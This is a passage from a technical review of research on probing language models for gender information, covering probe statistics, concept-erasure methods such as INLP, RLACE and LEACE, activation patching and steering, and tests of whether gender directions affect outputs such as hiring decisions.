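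For their own results, they therefore multiplied σ₀ by 1.4, which raises the required AUC to 0.577 and the required share to about 8%. To pass this stricter test 80% of the time, an ideal probe would need a share of about 12%. In simulations with a known separation, real probes needed roughly 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical share to detect the signal half the time.

The smaller the share of marked sentences, the more test sentences a probe needs, and the number rises quickly. If 1% of sentences are marked, an ideal probe needs about 9,100 test sentences for an even chance of detection, or 17,900 with the stricter test. Hai and Li argue that a chance-level result from a smaller sample should count as underpowered and not as evidence that a model is unbiased. This is sound advice for any probe.

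Hai and Li present their rule as the power analysis missing from research on probes, but *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed a method for estimating sample sizes. It uses a small pilot study to estimate how much data a researcher needs to tell two set-ups apart, such as two models or two probes. This fits the fifth-layer claim about BERT more closely, because that claim concerns a difference between layers and Hai and Li's rule only covers whether a score differs from chance.

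The formula for α does not transfer directly to occupation labels either, because every Winogender sentence names an occupation. We can still use the standard error if we count occupations instead of sentences. With 30 "male" and 30 "female" occupations, the standard error is 0.075, so a probe would need an AUC above about 0.62 to beat chance.

### Which layers scored highest

Hai and Li also trained probes on every layer of BERT and GPT-2 Small. When all sentences were marked, AUC was close to 1 at every layer, so there was no visible difference between layers. When neutral sentences were mixed in, the last layer was not the best for any of the four attributes in either model. The best layer beat it by 0.9 to 6.0 percentage points of AUC, with larger gains in BERT. In five of the eight model-attribute combinations, the best layer was the first or second.

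Hai and Li suggest that early layers do well because the evidence consists of individual words, which are easiest to read near the input. This fits the design, in which a single word determines the label. The pattern does not hold for all texts and scores, since Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's probes also predicted stated gender but did best in the last layer.

The evidence for avoiding the last layer is weak. If all 12 layers in each model were equally good and the eight results were independent, there would be about a 50% chance that the last layer never ranked best. The first two layers' results are harder to explain by luck, since they would be expected to rank best in only one or two of the eight comparisons. But the four attributes share the same contexts, so the comparisons are not fully independent.

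A difference between layers in the mixed test also does not necessarily mean that one layer contains more gender information. If every layer separates marked sentences almost perfectly, the limit is about 0.755 in all of them. Scores may still differ because the probe learns gender more easily in some layers while also fitting 210 random labels. The scan did not use occupation labels, so it cannot show where a stereotype is strongest.

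### Kernel and neural-network probes

The weak scores stayed weak even with classifiers that allow curved boundaries. Hai and Li compared the linear probe with a kernel support vector machine, which classifies a new example by its similarity to training examples, and a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units. They used 300 sentences and shares of 10%, 30% and 100% for every model and attribute, which made 72 comparisons.

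The kernel probe's AUC was a median of 0.068 lower than the linear probe's, and the neural network's was a median of 0.015 lower. The kernel probe never beat the linear probe by more than 0.005. The neural network did so in four cases, three of them on BERT, and its largest lead was 0.035. The linear probe detected a signal in 69 of the 72 cases, the neural network in 53 and the kernel probe in 46. At a share of 10%, even a small drop in AUC can make a probe miss the signal, because the best possible AUC is 0.595 and the test requires 0.577.

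This agrees with the theory. If the formula's assumptions hold, the evidence for "female" always increases with the linear probe's score, so no other classifier can rank the examples better, and no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can predict random labels better than chance.

The size of the losses is less certain, because Hai and Li describe only one setting for each nonlinear probe. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried ten settings for each of five types of probe and used validation data to choose among them. Similar tuning could have narrowed the gap, but it could also have helped the linear probe.

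Hai and Li's theory does include one case where a nonlinear probe might help. If hidden states lie on a curved surface, a linear probe measures the straight line between two classes and not the distance along the surface. On a sphere with curvature κ, points that are r apart along the surface are

(2/√κ) sin(√κ r/2)

apart in a straight line, which is never more than 2/√κ. However, in simulations with noise in all directions, even a detector that knew the exact sphere scored only 0.934, compared with 0.933 for the linear probe. For real language models, Hai and Li treat curvature as a possible explanation only, because their estimates of it can be off by 20% to 30%.

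### Stereotypes in neutral sentences

"The person works as a nurse" contains no gender word, but a model may still associate it with women. To test this, Hai and Li took the 16 professions that also occur in Zhao and colleagues' list and gave each an occupation label, "male" for nine, including carpenter, lawyer and doctor, and "female" for seven, including nurse, teacher and librarian. They combined each profession with five sentence frames and two neutral words, which made 160 sentences.

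They first used the probe trained on gender words to predict the occupation labels. Its AUC ranged from 0.688 to 0.873 and was highest for Qwen, followed by BERT (0.818). Every profession appeared equally often with male and female words in the probe's training data, so the probe could not have memorised an occupation's label. Like Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's results, this is evidence that the models associate occupations with a gender.

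The reported p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. The highest of the six that Hai and Li report is 0.000024, which matches the formula for σ₀ with an AUC of 0.688 and 160 independent sentences. But ten sentences about nurses are not independent of one another. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that if the results within each group are perfectly correlated, each group counts as a single observation. With 16 observations, the standard error rises from 0.046 to 0.150, and the p-value would be about 0.1 for the weakest model and about 0.006 for Qwen. The true p-values probably lie between these and the reported ones.

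The usual corrections for grouped data are also unreliable here, because they understate the uncertainty when there are few groups (*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, 2026). Shuffling the labels among the occupations would avoid this problem, and a computer could try all 11,440 ways to choose seven "female" occupations out of 16.

The 50% cutoff adds another source of error because it labels designers "female" although only 54% of them are women. Comparing the probe's scores with the percentage of women in each occupation would use more of the available information.

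Hai and Li then trained a linear probe on the occupation labels of the neutral sentences. It reached an AUC of 1.000 in every model, and they conclude that the stereotype is "fully linearly encoded". The design does not support this conclusion, because the same profession could appear in both the training and test data. Their appendix confirms that they grouped the sentences by context, a combination of profession and frame. "The person works as a nurse" and "The individual works as a nurse" stayed in the same part of the data, but "As a nurse, the person is highly respected" could be in another. If they assigned contexts to parts at random, there was a 99.9% chance that a test sentence's profession also occurred in the training data.

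The probe could therefore have memorised the labels of the 16 professions. Hai and Li compared their grouping with a random split and found a difference of at most 0.011 AUC, but they used gender words for that check. Gender words occur equally often in every context, so recognising the profession could not have helped the probe. Testing the probe on professions left out of training would show whether it had memorised the labels. For example, they could leave out one "male" and one "female" profession, train on the other 14, check whether the probe puts the two in the right order, and repeat this for all 63 such pairs.

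Even so, neutral sentences in real text can carry information about a label. For example, *TaCo* (2023) found that occupation alone predicts a person's gender with at least 62% accuracy in the biographies of *Bias in Bios*. Hai and Li simulated this by making the neutral sentences' labels agree with the stereotype more often than chance. When 75% of the labels agreed, the AUC levelled off between 0.64 and 0.69 as gender words became rare, instead of falling to 0.5, so a probe can score above chance on text with hardly any gender words. The 75% figure uses the main text's definition of the 0.75 setting, which fits the results better than the appendix's definition.

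## Does a model act on the gender information that a probe finds?

A model uses some of the gender information that probes find, but a probe's accuracy does not show how much. Researchers can test this directly by removing the information from the hidden states, letting the model finish its calculation and checking whether the output changes. Such edits have changed how often a model predicts that a nurse is a woman and which candidates it recommends for an interview. They have also shown that the direction a probe learns can be a poor estimate of the one the model uses.

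### Removing a direction from the hidden states

A linear probe with weights w uses only one number from a hidden state h, the weighted sum w · h. A projection sets that number to zero:

h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

For a hidden state of (2, −1) and a weight vector w of (1.5, 0.5), the dot product of the hidden state with w is 2.5, and so is the dot product of w with itself. The projection therefore subtracts w once and leaves (0.5, −1.5), which has a weighted sum of 0. Since the projection makes this sum 0 for every example, the probe then gives every example the same probability.

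A newly trained probe may still succeed by using other directions. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, projects out its direction, and repeats both steps on the result until new probes do little better than guessing. Each round removes one dimension, which may include some information unrelated to gender.

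RLACE, from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022), looks for the projection and the probe at the same time:

min over w, max over P: Σ_i loss(y_i, w · P h_i)

The projection P removes a fixed number of dimensions, sometimes only one. Training adjusts the probe's weights w to lower its loss and adjusts P to raise that loss, so the final P should leave little gender information for even a well-trained probe to use.

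Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) made this search unnecessary with *LEACE*. Their method relies on a simple fact: if the "female" and "male" hidden states have the same average m, no linear probe can achieve a lower logistic loss than a constant guess. The loss is convex, so the average loss within a class is never below the loss at the class's average score:

average loss ≥ P(female) × loss(female, w · m + b) + P(male) × loss(male, w · m + b)

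The right-hand side is the loss of a probe that gives every example the same score. For two labels, LEACE equalises the averages with

h′ = h − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − m) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d] d

where d is the difference between the two class averages, m is now the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Projecting out d also equalises the averages, but LEACE does so with the smallest possible average squared change to the hidden states. The guarantee covers the loss and not the accuracy. If a few extreme examples pull one class's average towards the other's, a flat boundary can still classify most examples correctly.

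None of these methods guarantees that a nonlinear classifier can't recover gender information. *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) tested INLP and RLACE on GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors. A linear classifier predicted a word's gender association with 100% accuracy before the edits, 55% after INLP and 54% after RLACE. A nonlinear classifier still reached 94% after INLP and 93% after RLACE. The layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so a model could keep using gender information that no linear probe can detect.

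The same team developed a nonlinear method called IGBP. It trains a small neural network to predict gender, moves each vector to the network's decision boundary, and repeats the process with new networks. The team then tested whether erasing gender information changes decisions. A classifier predicted people's occupations from BERT's hidden states for their online biographies, while BERT stayed fixed. The table shows percentages, and the gap in true positive rates between women and men is combined over all occupations.

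| Erasure method | Occupation accuracy | Gap between women and men | Accuracy of a nonlinear gender probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 15.6 | 99.3 |
| INLP | 75.7 | 13.5 | 95.8 |
| RLACE | 79.8 | 13.5 | 98.6 |
| IGBP | 78.8 | 9.9 | 69.7 |

The gap shrank most with the method that left the least gender information. This supports the causal claim that the occupation classifier had used gender information. It provides little evidence about BERT's own predictions, because the classifier is built on top of BERT.

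### Amnesic probing

To study a language model's own predictions, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) erased a property from the hidden states with INLP and let the model continue from the edited vectors. They called the method *Amnesic Probing*. If the model relies on the property, its predictions should change. Any erasure does some damage, however, so the comparison is with an edit that removes the same number of random directions:

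effect = change after erasing the property − change after erasing random directions

Suppose removing 20 gender directions lowers BERT's probability of "she" in a sentence about a nurse by 15 percentage points, and removing 20 random directions lowers it by 3. The effect of the gender directions is then 12 points.

Elazar and colleagues applied the method to grammatical properties such as part of speech. They found that a probe's accuracy for a property did not predict how much BERT's word predictions depended on that property. This undermines the general assumption that a model relies most on the properties a probe detects most easily, although the result does not concern gender.

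In such a test, a change in the output is more informative than no change. If the output changes much more than it does when random directions are erased, the model used something in the erased directions. If the output doesn't change, the model may not have used gender information, or it may have used a direction that the erasure missed. Later layers can also restore the erased information. If a researcher erases it only from a pronoun's hidden state after BERT's fifth layer, attention in the sixth layer can copy it again from "engineer". A fair test of the fifth layer would therefore erase the information from every token's hidden state. It would also mask the pronoun, so that BERT has to predict "he" or "she".

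### When the probe's direction changes little

Fabien Roger, in a post on the forum LessWrong, tested gender directions in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. The test uses two sentences that differ only in gender, such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". The model processes the "his" sentence, but at one layer the hidden states receive their component along the tested direction from the "her" sentence. This technique is called activation patching. The success of a direction is

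success = [P(pink | patched) − P(pink | his)] / [P(pink | her) − P(pink | his)]

If "pink" has a probability of 8% after "her", 2% after "his" and 5% after the exchange, the success is 0.5.

The direction from an ordinary trained probe did poorly, hardly better than the difference between the vectors that GPT-J uses to score "she" and "he" as the next word. RLACE's direction did much better. Of the existing methods in the main comparison, only RLACE generalized from simple training sentences to harder ones, and its direction also worked to some extent in French. In a follow-up on models of various sizes, the mean-difference direction did nearly as well as RLACE's and took almost no computing time.

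The same researcher had earlier found a similar contrast in the 48-layer version of GPT-2. When the researcher projected out a trained classifier's direction halfway through the network, a new classifier could still identify the gender of a sentence with 90% accuracy, down from 95%, and the model's text hardly changed. Removing the single direction found by RLACE reduced accuracy to about 50% and sometimes led the model to write "she" where "he" was more appropriate. The two directions overlapped considerably, with a cosine similarity of 0.6.

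One reader objected that the classifier's direction was mostly an accident. If one plane separates the classes almost perfectly, many others do too, and the few examples near the boundary determine which one training selects. This matches the theory that when a probe is trained for long enough, only the support vectors determine its final direction. Roger replied that the classifier was right about nearly all examples, so it had not learned only about outliers. A weight penalty also made no difference. More importantly, both agreed that a correlation between hidden states and labels does not identify the direction a model uses.

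The first explanation of the GPT-2 result was the wrong way round because two plots had each other's titles. The corrected version is that the classifier had found a direction with a clean separation between the classes, while RLACE had found one with a large difference between them. An example shows why this matters. Suppose hidden states have two entries:

| | Average, "female" | Average, "male" | Standard deviation within each class |
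|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Second entry | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

A well-trained classifier relies almost entirely on the second entry, which separates the classes nearly perfectly. After that entry is removed, a new classifier can still use the first and be right about 84% of the time, assuming normal distributions. If the next layer adds the two entries, the removal reduces the difference between the classes' average sums only from 8 to 6. Projecting out the mean-difference direction, (3, 1), instead gives both classes the same averages. The difference between the average sums is then zero, and a new linear classifier does no better than chance.

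Roger credits the explanation to Haghighatkhah and colleagues (2022). *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* shows that a single projection along the mean difference can remove a linear separation that INLP needs many rounds to remove, with less damage to other information. Ravfogel has said that the contrast also surprised the developers of INLP. They had begun work on RLACE hoping to prove that INLP was optimal, and found that it is not optimal for classification. A probe whose training stops very early stays closer to the mean difference, so the stopping time could also affect how well the probe's direction works in an intervention.

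Roger later became less confident about part of the GPT-J work. The post had also proposed a method that searches directly for the direction with the highest patching success. This method slightly outperformed RLACE on handwritten sentences but did much worse on ordinary web text with swapped pronouns and names, where the mean difference still worked reasonably well. Removing the gender direction also failed to reduce bias consistently on standard benchmarks. This is not very surprising, because most of the test sentences stated a gender through "he" or "she", and a direction that controls how the model continues such sentences may not control which gender the model associates with engineers.

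### Erasing more or less than gender

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe is likely to use features that merely correlate with a concept, even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. If most nurses in the training sentences are women, for example, a probe for stated gender may give some weight to hospitals. Projecting out the probe's direction then removes some information about hospitals and leaves some about gender. Repeating the projection can make matters worse. Iskander and colleagues, citing this work, note that every round shortens the vectors, and after enough rounds nothing is left of them.

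Ravfogel accepts that such cases exist but maintains that the methods work well in practice. The disagreement matters most for occupation labels, because erasing everything that predicts them also erases part of what distinguishes a nurse from an engineer. If BERT then gives "he" and "she" more equal probabilities, the edit may have removed a stereotype, or it may have removed other information about the job. A researcher can check this by testing whether the edited model still distinguishes occupations that have the same label, such as nurses and librarians.

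### Do probe scores predict biased outputs?

Another way to connect probes with behaviour is to compare many models and check whether those with higher internal scores also produce more biased outputs. This requires no edits to hidden states, but it can establish only a correlation.

An early study, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2021), found no reliable link across tasks and languages between bias scores for word vectors and the bias of systems built on those vectors. The scores came from an embedding-association test, which measures, for example, whether career words lie closer to male names and family words closer to female names. But the test compares distances between chosen lists of words and does not use a trained probe.

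Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) used a probe in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They trained copies of RoBERTa either to recognise occupations in biographies or to resolve pronouns, with ordinary training data or with data altered to reduce bias. For each copy, they used description length to calculate how much the probe compressed the gender labels. They also calculated CEAT, a version of the association test for vectors that depend on context. The table shows R², the share of the variation in output bias that a straight line based on the internal score accounts for. "Retraining" means they froze the language model and trained a new final classifier on the original, biased data.

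| Output bias | Compression | Compression, after retraining | CEAT | CEAT, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns: gap in F1 between stereotypical and other sentences | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Biographies: total gap in true positive rates | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Biographies: total gap in precision | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Compression was clearly the better predictor, especially for pronouns. However, much of the correlation of 0.82 comes from the difference between models trained with and without counterfactual data augmentation, which rewrites gendered words. Two of the four training methods used it, and their models had an average compression of about 1.5 and F1 gaps of 2.3 and 2.4 points. Models trained with the other two methods had a compression of about 2.0 and gaps of 6.6 and 7.3 points. Augmentation could have lowered compression and the F1 gap separately,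 so the correlation does not show that the information in the hidden states caused the biased answers.

In the biographies experiment, balancing the training data made the model's predictions less biased but left most of the gender information in place. With the original data, the gap in true positive rates correlated at 0.76 with the percentage of women in an occupation. Orgad and colleagues then discarded examples until each occupation had as many women as men. The correlation fell to 0.32, but compression fell only from 4.12 to 3.57, and retraining the final classifier brought the correlation back to 0.70. Balancing the data had therefore mainly changed the classifier. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing and recommend using compression to detect it.

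The evidence for that recommendation is mixed. Deleting names and gender words from the training biographies lowered compression much further, to 1.70, but the correlation after retraining was 0.71, almost the same as with balanced data. On other measures of output bias, the models trained without gender words did better.

In a further test, they kept RoBERTa fixed from the start and trained only a classifier on top of it. Training on balanced data again reduced the bias, to a correlation of 0.15. The hidden states were the same whichever data the classifier was trained on, so any probe would have given the same score in both cases. This is direct evidence that a probe score cannot determine how biased a system will be.

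For pronoun resolution, the probe read the hidden state of a profession word with all pronouns masked and predicted its occupation label. New professions entered the data gradually, so the probe had to predict labels for professions it had not yet seen. On RoBERTa before any training for the task, compression was 0.96, so the hidden states did not help the probe. Training the model to resolve pronouns raised compression to 1.98. WinoBias has only 40 occupations, and the online code heavily penalises confident mistakes by a probe that has seen few examples, so the 0.96 result does not rule out a general association between occupations and gender in ordinary RoBERTa.

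### Names and occupations in newer models

An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, studied four chat and language models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. They estimated a gender direction from nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he". The projections of first names' hidden states onto this direction matched the share of women among people with those names. Mentioning an occupation moved a name's projection towards the gender more common in that occupation, with the largest shifts for names that both women and men use.

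They then inserted 470 names into biographies from 28 occupations and asked each model for the person's occupation, using over 12 million prompts. The biographies contained no other names or gendered pronouns. Llama 3.1 8B recognised pastors more often when they had a man's name and dietitians more often when they had a woman's. Because only the name changed, this is causal evidence that names affect the model's answers.

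The evidence about hidden states is only correlational. For each occupation, An and colleagues calculated the correlation between a name's projection and the probability of the correct answer, and the correlation between the share of people with that name who are women and accuracy. Across 28 occupations, these two correlations correlated with each other at 0.61 for Llama (95% interval roughly 0.3 to 0.8) and 0.76 for Mistral 7B (roughly 0.5 to 0.9). As a test for biased behaviour, the internal measure gave false negatives for "nurse" and "journalist" and false positives for "physician" and "accountant".

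Even a perfect correlation would not show that the models used this direction. The projection tracks how strongly a name is associated with women, as do birth records. If women's names make "dietitian" more likely, its probability will correlate with both, whether or not the models use the direction. To test that, one would have to change the projection while keeping the name the same.

*It's How You Ask* asked models to write emails, job applications and resignation letters, and told them which name to sign off with. A linear probe on Llama-3.2-3B identified the name's gender with an accuracy of up to 0.717, but the name had no significant effect on the length, complexity or style of the text. The writing style of the request was easier to detect, with an accuracy of 0.988, and did affect the response. The paper concludes that the network represents the name's gender, but that this does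 not influence what it writes.

The data support a weaker conclusion, partly because the probe and the null result probably concern different models. According to a footnote, results come from GPT-4 unless the text specifies another model, and the section on names does not. The study exchanged hidden states in Llama only between requests in different styles, so that experiment did not test the effect of names. Length and complexity also do not show whether a model would associate the name with an occupation.

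### Steering a model along a gender direction

Edits to newer models provide stronger evidence that gender directions can affect outputs. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, asked eight models which gender a sentence indicates and calculated

s = P(female words) − P(male words)

for the next word. They then computed a weighted version of the mean difference in which sentences with a larger s count more, and projected it out at one layer. The table shows four of the models. "Bias" is the root mean square of s, so 0 means no preference for either gender in any sentence.

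| Model | Correlation of projection and s | Bias before | Bias after removing the plain mean difference | Bias after removing the weighted one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

The high correlations are partly a product of the method, since the model's own outputs determine the weights. They also don't reliably indicate how well the edit works. The correlation is 0.98 for both Mistral-Nemo and Llama, but the edit removed almost all of the measured bias in one and only half of it in the other. The drop in bias is causal evidence that the models use these directions. Calling all of it bias is questionable, though, because half of the sentences still contained their gender words, and a strong preference for one gender is the right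 answer in those sentences.

A test with sentences about occupations, such as one in which a surgeon reassures a patient, was more relevant to stereotypes. In Qwen 1.8B, the projection correlated at 0.82 with the model's preference for "she" over "he", but most sentences fell on the female side of the direction, even when the model preferred "he". Cyberey and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the average hidden state for sentences about occupations. When they then subtracted twice the component along the direction, which reverses its sign, the model's pronoun preferences reversed too. General damage to the model would not easily explain this reversal.

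### Female-leaning layers and male answers

A direction can influence a model's answer and still predict it badly. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) showed this in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, using four models that answer questions about images. They asked the models to guess the gender of workers in more than 800 generated pictures, which covered 15 occupations and had faces hidden or missing. The models answered "male" for hairdressers 88% to 97% of the time, although 92% of US hairdressers are women.

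The researchers measured associations inside the models by comparing the hidden states of image patches with the vectors of gendered words and scoring whether the 20 nearest words were mostly male or female. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the score leaned female in the middle layers and fell sharply before the output. Someone who looked only at the middle layers would often predict the wrong answer.

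Two interventions tested whether the middle layers affect the model's answers. In the first, Marin-Llobet and colleagues removed a gender direction from the image's hidden states at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL. The share of "female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses, from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, from 50% to 40% for librarians and from 45% to 30% for pilots. Each occupation had 20 images, so the change for librarians was two images.

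In the second, they added the mean difference in hidden states between pictures of visibly female and visibly male people. For three occupations that the model usually labelled male, the average share of "female" answers rose from about 22% to 100%. A random vector of the same length had almost no effect, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. Adding the original vector in late layers did not change the answers, but hidden states are several times longer there, so the same vector is a much smaller change.

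These experiments support the claim that the female-leaning signal pushes answers towards "female" but is usually outweighed by something else. They do not identify what weakens the signal in the late layers. The pattern may not hold for text-only input, because when the team gave Qwen2-VL only the names of occupations, the female association of nurses, florists and librarians grew stronger in layers closer to the output.

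### Hiring decisions

In the most practical test, Karvonen and Marks (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025) gave models the same résumés for IT jobs with different names and pronouns and asked whether to interview the candidate. With short prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated candidates almost equally across gender and race. When the prompt also described a real company's culture or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of women and Black candidates.

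The models preferred women for IT jobs, even though most IT workers are men and a probe that found a male association with these jobs would suggest a preference for men. An association between an occupation and a gender therefore doesn't determine which group a model will favour.

For the four open models, Karvonen and Marks calculated gender and race directions from a separate set of artificial prompts. They took the difference between two groups' average hidden states, divided each entry by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1. They then edited every token in every layer:

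h′ = h − (h · u_gender − b_gender) u_gender − (h · u_race − b_race) u_race

where u is the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups along it. Instead of setting the component to zero, the edit moves every candidate to the midpoint. Setting it to zero had made the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit reduced the differences in interview rates to under 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to under 1 point. On a general knowledge test, three of the models lost at most 1.1 points and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. The directions came from other prompts, so the result is unlikely to depend on quirks of the résumés.

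This is good causal evidence that gender and race information in the hidden states affected hiring decisions. It is weaker evidence about gender alone because the edit removed the gender and race directions together. A comparison with random directions would also help, particularly for Gemma-3 12B, whose overall acceptance rate with realistic prompts rose from 53.5% to 67.0%.

A newly trained linear probe could probably still find gender in the edited hidden states, even though the models had largely stopped acting on it. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation changes the direction, so moving candidates to the midpoint along it does not fully equalise the group averages. Karvonen and Marks were not trying to erase every association. They note that an edited model might still link nursing with caregiving, and through caregiving with women, while treating male and female applicants alike.
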